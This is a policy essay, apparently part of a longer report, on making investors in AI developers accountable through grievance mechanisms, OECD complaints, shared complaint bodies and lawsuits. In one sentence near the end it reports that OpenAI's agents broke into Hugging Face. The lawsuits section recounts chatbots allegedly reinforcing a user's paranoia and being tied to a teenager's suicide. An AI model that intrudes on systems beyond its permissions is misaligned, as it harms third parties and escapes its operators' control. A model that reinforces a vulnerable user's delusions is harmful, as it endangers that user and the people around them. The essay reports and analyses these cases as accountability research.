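A venture capital fund buys a stake in a young company, often 10% to 25%, and usually takes a seat on its board. Its contract typically entitles it to regular financial reports and lets the holders of its class of shares jointly veto large decisions such as a sale. These rights exist to protect the fund's money, but a director can also ask to see safety tests. Young AI companies spend quickly and raise money again every year or two, and new investors tend to be wary when existing ones refuse to take part.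 A venture fund, unlike a lender, can therefore regain leverage with each funding round. But a developer with plenty of willing investors can replace a fund that asks difficult questions.

A corporate shareholder may own a large stake and still have few formal rights. In March 2025 the *New York Times* reported from court filings that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer.

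An investor's formal rights can understate its influence. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, other investors lobbied for his reinstatement, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The investors were protecting their investment, and nothing suggests that they would do as much for people the company had harmed. But a company in Microsoft's position could not plausibly tell a complaint body that it had no influence.

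An index fund holds shares in every company in a stock market index, so its managers can't sell a company's shares over its conduct. They can only vote and talk to the company's management. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of such funds, often hold around a fifth of a big American company between them. That is enough to swing many votes, but not at Alphabet or Meta, whose founders control most of the votes through special shares. A pension fund with a small holding has even less influence, unless it also invests in venture funds, where it can negotiate terms before committing money.

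Like a development bank, a commercial bank that lends for a data centre has the most influence before it signs the loan. But it often shares the loan with many other banks and may sell its part later. If a technology company issues bonds instead, the banks that arrange the sale earn a fee and have little to do with the project afterwards.

### The Equator Principles and data centres

The Equator Principles, which a group of banks launched in 2003, are voluntary rules for financing large projects. About 130 financial institutions now follow them, according to *Bank Human Rights Complaints Channels*, a guide by BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks. For riskier projects, the borrower must run a grievance channel for the people affected, but those people have nobody to complain to if the bank itself ignored the rules.

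BankTrack took this gap to the UN's human rights experts in 2023. It reported that in 2024 the experts expressed concern and called for an effective grievance mechanism. The steering committee of the Equator Principles replied that the initiative meets its UN obligations through what its member banks do. In its *Open Response to BankTrack and Colleagues*, the Equator Principles association also denied that it needs its own mechanism, and pointed to the tools it has developed for individual projects. BankTrack now forwards complaints to the banks through its own website, but cannot make them respond.

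In May 2026 the Equator Principles (2026) published data centre guidance written by the engineering firm Arup. It creates no new requirements, and its opening disclaimer includes the sentence "No rights can be derived from this publication." Residents therefore could not enforce the guidance against a bank, though they could quote it.

Much of Arup's advice is sensible. Banks should start by assuming that a data centre may do significant harm until the borrower shows otherwise. A centre on undeveloped land, one that uses water-intensive cooling in a dry region, or one with a new gas plant on site is likely to fall into Category A, the riskiest, and an independent consultant must then review the project. Arup also advises banks to consider off-site substations, power lines, gas supply and water treatment, which can do more damage than the building. Data centres often need power before the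 grid can supply it, so developers increasingly build their own gas-fired generation.

The guidance is weaker on responsibility for emissions from electricity use. In a common arrangement, the borrower builds the shell and a tenant installs and runs the servers. The tenant's emissions then count as the borrower's indirect emissions, which the Principles do not require it to report. Arup estimates that electricity use can account for up to 80% of a data centre's lifetime emissions, before any renewable energy or offsets, so the borrower could leave out most of those emissions and still comply.

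Arup recommends a study of the financial risks of moving to a low-carbon economy if a data centre's operations emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a centre reaches that level by using 250 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of about 29 megawatts. Most of the largest centres, which the guidance puts at roughly 50 megawatts to a gigawatt, would exceed it.

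Arup acknowledges that data centres can create risks to privacy and free expression, for example where a government can demand access to data stored there. But it notes that operators usually don't control how customers use the services, and leaves the question to each bank's own list of excluded or sensitive industries. The Principles therefore don't help a person whose government watches them using software in a bank-financed data centre.

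Many AI data centres will also fall outside the Principles, which cover loans tied to a particular project, including bridge loans and refinancing, but not ordinary corporate borrowing or bond sales. A company as large as Microsoft or Amazon can pay for a data centre from its own cash or by selling bonds.

### What eight banks offer

BankTrack found eight large commercial banks with a process for complaints from people harmed by the banks' customers. Three of them, all Japanese, use a shared body called JaCER, which had 70 member companies when BankTrack published its guide.

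| Route | Began | Coverage | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANZ, Australia | 2021 | Large business borrowers, worldwide | Three eligible complaints, none accepted |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | 2023 | Complaints from Australia's First Nations people about loans of at least A$5 million | No complaints in its 2024 financial year |
| National Australia Bank | By 2019 | Customers and suppliers | In 2024, one complaint outside its scope and one withdrawn |
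| ABN AMRO, Netherlands | 2024 | Current borrowers registered in the Netherlands | Pilot until the end of 2026 |
| Deutsche Bank, Germany | 2023 | Human rights and environmental harm, with unclear limits | No case register |
| JaCER, for MUFG, SMBC and Mizuho | 2022 | Members and their supply chains | 162 cases, without members' names |

None of these mechanisms is a complaint body like those at the development banks. Bank staff or an expert chosen by the bank handle most of the cases, and none of the banks has given investigators the right to examine its conduct and report to the board. JaCER is more independent, but it cannot require members to take part.

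In 2011 ANZ lent money through a Cambodian subsidiary to Phnom Penh Sugar, whose plantation, according to complainants, involved forced evictions and child labour. In 2014 two NGOs complained on behalf of 681 displaced families to Australia's National Contact Point, the government office that hears complaints under the OECD Guidelines (figures from Karaman's legal summary of the case). In 2018 the office criticised ANZ's decision to take on the company and recommended that the bank create a way to resolve grievances. In 2020 ANZ agreed to compensate the families, the only case BankTrack knows of in which a commercial bank has directly paid people harmed by a company it financed. ANZ then spent 18 months consulting human rights groups on its new grievance process, which it opened in 2021.

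The new process has not yet produced anything comparable. ANZ lists three eligible complaints but accepted none of them. They concerned an extractive project in Australia, a manufacturer in India and an energy company in Indonesia. The Australian complaint came from Tiwi Islanders who objected to the bank's lending to the gas company Santos. ANZ asked Santos to take part, but Santos did not consent, and ANZ closed the case after 13 months. ANZ closed the Indonesian case in September 2026 after holding a "listening session" with representatives of the people affected.

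The obstacle in the Santos case is common. Banks promise their customers confidentiality, so they ask a customer's permission before they discuss a complaint about it, or even confirm that they lend to it. The company accused of the harm can therefore end the process by refusing. If the customer refuses, ANZ says it will still consider its own part in the harm and try to persuade the customer to join. A better solution is to have customers consent in advance through a standard clause in every loan agreement, which costs almost nothing if the bank adopts it early. An AI investor should do the same, particularly since the press release announcing the deal often names the investor, leaving little to keep secret.

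### Taking an investor to a National Contact Point

The National Contact Points are the only existing complaint route that covers every kind of private funder. A person or group with a legitimate interest can write to the office in the country where the investor has its headquarters or where the harm occurred, provided that country is one of the 51 that follow the Guidelines. The complaint should explain the harm, the investor's connection to it and what the investor failed to do. If the office accepts the case, it offers mediation. If mediation fails, some offices publish a finding on whether the investor broke the Guidelines, but none can order the investor to pay.

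The result of a complaint depends heavily on the country. The campaigners who won the Norwegian finding about the state fund's stake in POSCO complained in three countries in 2012. In the Netherlands, the pension fund ABP and its manager APG also held a small stake, but they negotiated and agreed to use their influence on POSCO. The South Korean office rejected the complaint about POSCO itself. The Norwegian finding set the precedent, but the Dutch agreement was more useful to the villagers, who needed shareholders to press the company.

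The closest case to AI concerned Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer of surveillance cameras that also sells face-recognition technology. In 2020 the Society for Threatened Peoples, a human rights group, complained to the Swiss office about the bank UBS's links to the company. The dispute raised the question of whether a bank has a business relationship with a company whose shares it holds for customers, or only because an index includes them. Every manager of index funds that include AI companies will face the same question. If no such relationship exists, most of the money that ordinary savers have in AI falls outside the Guidelines. It seems more reasonable to recognise the relationship and expect less of the investor.

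The route is particularly weak for American investors, who supply much of the money in AI, because the US office has traditionally offered mediation without deciding whether a company broke the Guidelines. The process is also slow. The Cambodian families waited six years from complaint to compensation. But the Australian office's recommendation led ANZ to create a complaint process, so campaigners who want an AI investor to set up a complaint body could reasonably start by filing a complaint under the Guidelines.

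### One body for three lenders

Several investors can share a complaint body. The German and Dutch development lenders, DEG and FMO, established the Independent Complaints Mechanism in 2014, and the French lender Proparco joined in 2019. All three mostly finance private companies, some through private equity funds, so their business resembles an AI investor's more than the World Bank's does.

The shared body's new rules, in DEG, FMO and Proparco's *ICM Policy* (2026), took effect on 1 March. Three independent experts each serve a single five-year term. They cannot have worked for any of the lenders in the four years before their term, and cannot do so for five years after it. They alone decide which complaints to admit and, after a preliminary review, whether to investigate. A complaint can come from a single person. Every new contract must allow the experts to see the client's records and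 visit the site.

The rules also avoid two problems that the Cambodian microfinance case exposed at the IFC. The experts interpret the lenders' policies themselves and must do so without bias. They publish an investigation report within five working days of finishing it, so no board can delay the report while preparing a response. Management may disagree with a finding but must give its reasons.

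The lenders still largely control funding and remedies. Their management boards provide the budget and approve the action plan, while the supervisory boards, which oversee management, receive the plan only for information. Berry and Lou (2025) warned about this in *Urging Crucial Updates to the Independent Complaints Mechanism* when the policy was in draft, arguing that these supervisory boards are much less involved in daily business than the World Bank's directors, so managers have more opportunity to interfere.

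The Independent Complaints Mechanism has a small caseload. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 15 new complaints. The experts admitted three, combining two into one case, and rejected ten, mostly because the complaints did not concern environmental or social harm or the lender had not financed the company. The other two were awaiting a decision at the end of the year. Including older complaints, the body handled seven cases, fewer than the Inspection Panel has now.

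One of the new cases came from a fishing community in Conakry, Guinea, whose members say the construction of a hotel displaced them without adequate compensation. Proparco signed its contract with the hotel's owners before it joined the shared body, so the contract did not give the experts access to the company's records. The fund that Proparco manages was also in a dispute with the owners over repayment of its investment, which left the owners little reason to cooperate. By the end of 2025 the experts still had no project documents. The experts want the lenders to amend old contracts before anyone complains. A new body for AI investors would start with the same problem, because none of the developers they have already funded would have agreed to open their records. Member investors could require a clause granting access as a condition of joining a developer's next funding round.

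The body's oldest case shows how little a good procedure can do after an investor leaves. In 2016 people in Bargny, Senegal, including women who dried fish on land beside the Sendou coal plant, complained about the plant, which FMO had helped finance. The experts found breaches in 2017, and five problems remained unresolved in October 2023, including the women's livelihoods, land titles and coal storage. FMO sold its loans to the company Kebe Capital in April 2025. The experts returned to Bargny in June and planned another report, but FMO can no longer threaten to withhold anything from the plant's owner.

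A shared complaint body can also reach different decisions for different lenders on the same complaint. In 2020, five communities in Liberia complained about a nearby gold mine that had borrowed from FirstRand, a South African bank that the lenders supported. According to BankTrack, the complaint failed at FMO on technical grounds but went ahead at DEG and Proparco. Three of the communities later withdrew, and the experts are monitoring the agreements that the other two reached with the mine. The 2026 policy should make such splits less likely because it gives all three lenders one set of procedures, but the experts still judge each lender by its own environmental and social policy.

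The most confusing new rule gives people harmed through financial intermediaries fewer rights when the lender applies its standards more broadly. If a lender applies its standards to everything an intermediary finances, a person harmed by one of the intermediary's borrowers can ask for an investigation but not for mediation. If the lender applies them to only one class of loans, a person harmed within that class can ask for either. SOMO, Both ENDS and Inclusive Development International object that the lenders prefer the broad approach, which would keep most people harmed through intermediaries out of mediation. They also criticise the body's inability to start an investigation on its own, and wanted a commitment to at least three dedicated staff.

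The rule is more generous when a lender buys shares in an intermediary, because both routes stay open. A private equity fund counts as an intermediary under the policy. If FMO owned part of a venture fund that had backed a credit-scoring start-up, a borrower wrongly rejected by the start-up's software might already be able to complain, though few would know that FMO was involved.

### How AI investors could share one

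Accountability Counsel's Berry (2026), in *New Independent Complaints Mechanism Policy Provides Helpful Guidance for Shared Accountability Models*, recommends that other institutions copy the arrangement and suggests that a shared body could serve the Equator Principles banks. Ashraf, Karaki and Bilal (2023), in *Enhancing complaints mechanisms of European development finance institutions*, judged the arrangement cost-effective compared with the complaint bodies of similar lenders, but noted that it can be expensive for small lenders that assign fewer than two full-time staff to complaints. They proposed that Europe's development lenders eventually create a mechanism open to all of them.

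For AI investors the savings would be larger. If ten funds that each invest $500 million a year shared a body with 30 cases, each fund's cost would fall from 1.7% of its annual investments to 0.17%. Sharing also suits AI investment because a dozen investors may own parts of the same developer. Without a shared body, someone harmed by that developer would have to find and approach each investor, and the developer would have to answer the same questions a dozen times.

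The shared body should investigate the developer's conduct once and then report on each investor separately, because the investors will have known different things. Suppose a chatbot company's lead investor sat on its board and read complaints about the product for a year, while a smaller investor received only quarterly accounts. The body could find that the lead investor contributed to the harm and owes a remedy, and that the smaller investor is only linked to the harm and should use its votes to influence the company. The pooled remedy fund could pay the victim immediately and then recover the money from the lead investor.

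The shared complaint body needs a rule on leaving. SMBC, one of the Japanese banks that use JaCER, left the Equator Principles in 2024, and any other member can do the same. An investor that leaves the shared body should stay bound for every investment it made as a member, and it should pay its contribution to the running costs in advance.

Investors should also be careful about acting together. Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, alleging that the firms had used their combined holdings to reduce coal production. AI investors who jointly told a developer to withdraw a product could face a similar claim. To limit the risk, a shared complaint body could publish its findings and let each member decide separately what to do.

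### Suing the investor

A victim who can find a lawyer may prefer to sue, but under company law, owning shares in a company does not normally make an investor liable for what the company does. Victims have therefore based their cases on what a large partner did for the developer, not on its stake.

The best-known example is the case against Google over Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. Its founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense use. That August, Google rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion. In October, Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Because the deal came after Setzer's death, she relied mostly on Google's earlier ties to the company, including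 the founders' work at Google and the computing it supplied. She argued that Google had in effect provided a component of a defective product and had helped the company do wrong. Google replied that it was a separate company and had no role in designing or managing the app.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case, including the claims that Google was liable as a component maker and for aiding and abetting. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Her ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove her claims. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI told the court they had agreed to settle with her and with families in other states, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible.

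A lawsuit against Microsoft is based on a different legal theory. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. The estate accuses Microsoft of approving the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 while knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. At the start of 2026, no court had ruled on this claim.

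Garcia's case took about 15 months from filing to settlement, far less than the decade the women of Bargny have waited. Courts can also award money and force companies to hand over their records. But settlements often keep both the evidence and the sum secret, and few lawyers would take a case about a rejected job application.

Lawsuits also give investors a troubling reason to avoid learning about safety. The estate's case against Microsoft depends on Microsoft having taken part in a safety decision, so a cautious lawyer might well advise the next large investor to stay out of safety reviews, read as little as possible and leave the decision to the developer. Ignorance is a much weaker defence under John Ruggie's test, which is based on what an investor should have known. A complaint body that applied this test would give investors a reason to examine safety risks. Lawsuits and a complaint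 body can work together if investors expect the body to credit a serious attempt to prevent harm, even one that failed.

### Why a private investor would agree

No single backer has the power over private investors that the US Congress had over the World Bank when it threatened to cut off the bank's funding. The eight banks give some idea of what might replace that power.

Law has worked best, though only up to a point. Deutsche Bank opened its complaint process the year a German supply chain act began to require one. In 2024 the European Union adopted a wider directive that requires large companies to look for human rights harm in their operations and supply chains and to accept complaints. But it does not require banks to examine the customers they lend to, and in late 2025 the EU's governments and parliament agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion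 in turnover, starting in 2029. A venture fund that manages billions with fifty employees would not be covered. A law meant for AI investors should therefore base its threshold on the money they manage rather than their number of employees.

Large public investors could make joining a complaint body a condition of investing. Venture funds raise new money every few years from pension funds, universities and state funds, which often negotiate extra terms in a separate letter. If investors who together supply 30% of a new fund asked its managers to join a shared complaint body, the managers would have to take the request seriously. This pressure is the closest substitute for the threat from Congress, but it is weakest on the most successful funds, which turn investors away and can accept money from investors who make no such demands. A government that invests in an AI company alongside private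 funds is better placed, because it can write the condition into the deal for everybody.

Some insurers have responded to AI risks by trying to limit their cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. An insurer that still covered these risks could offer a lower premium to investors with a complaint body, because it would learn of problems from complaints while they were still cheap to fix. But liability policies commonly forbid the customer to admit fault without the insurer's consent, and a complaint body publishes findings of fault. The insurer would have to waive that term for the body's reports, and it might reasonably want a cap on payments in return.

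Reputation matters most to companies that the public knows, such as Microsoft. It has done little to move banks. The Equator Principles still have no complaint body after more than twenty years, despite steady campaigning and criticism from UN experts. ANZ gave way only after a notorious case, a government finding and several years of pressure. Most venture funds have no customers among the public to lose.

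An investor may also have selfish reasons to agree. A complaint gives it an early and fairly cheap warning about a company it has put a lot of money into, from someone the company's managers do not employ. Investors in OpenAI, for instance, would presumably have liked to hear about the security problems before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Still, an investor can get much of this information privately, without publishing anything or paying victims, so self-interest alone is unlikely to produce a body that outsiders can trust.

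The main objection is that most investors are too small to police a developer. A fund with 0.5% of a company cannot rewrite the company's safety tests, and forcing the fund to investigate every complaint would encourage it to invest elsewhere. A shared body could divide the work according to influence. An investor with a board seat, a stake of at least 5% or more than $10 million in the company would have to follow the full rules on due diligence and incidents. Other investors would have to pass on complaints and explain how they had voted.

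A single investor's contract would be enough to give the body access to a developer, whatever the size of the investor's stake. Suppose a developer raises $1 billion from 25 investors, and only five of them, who together put in $150 million, belong to the shared body. If their contracts require the developer to open its records to the body, the body's investigators can examine everything the developer did. They could not judge the other 20 investors, who had not agreed to it, but the published report would show what those investors' money had paid for.

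The developer could instead find another $150 million from investors who set no such condition. Popular developers could easily do this today, so a voluntary body would probably begin with weaker developers and miss the companies that worry people most. To reach the leading developers, the body would have to include a few investors they can't easily replace, such as the large technology companies that supply both their money and their computing. These technology companies also have the most to fear from a complaint body, so they are unlikely to join unless a government or court gives them a strong reason.
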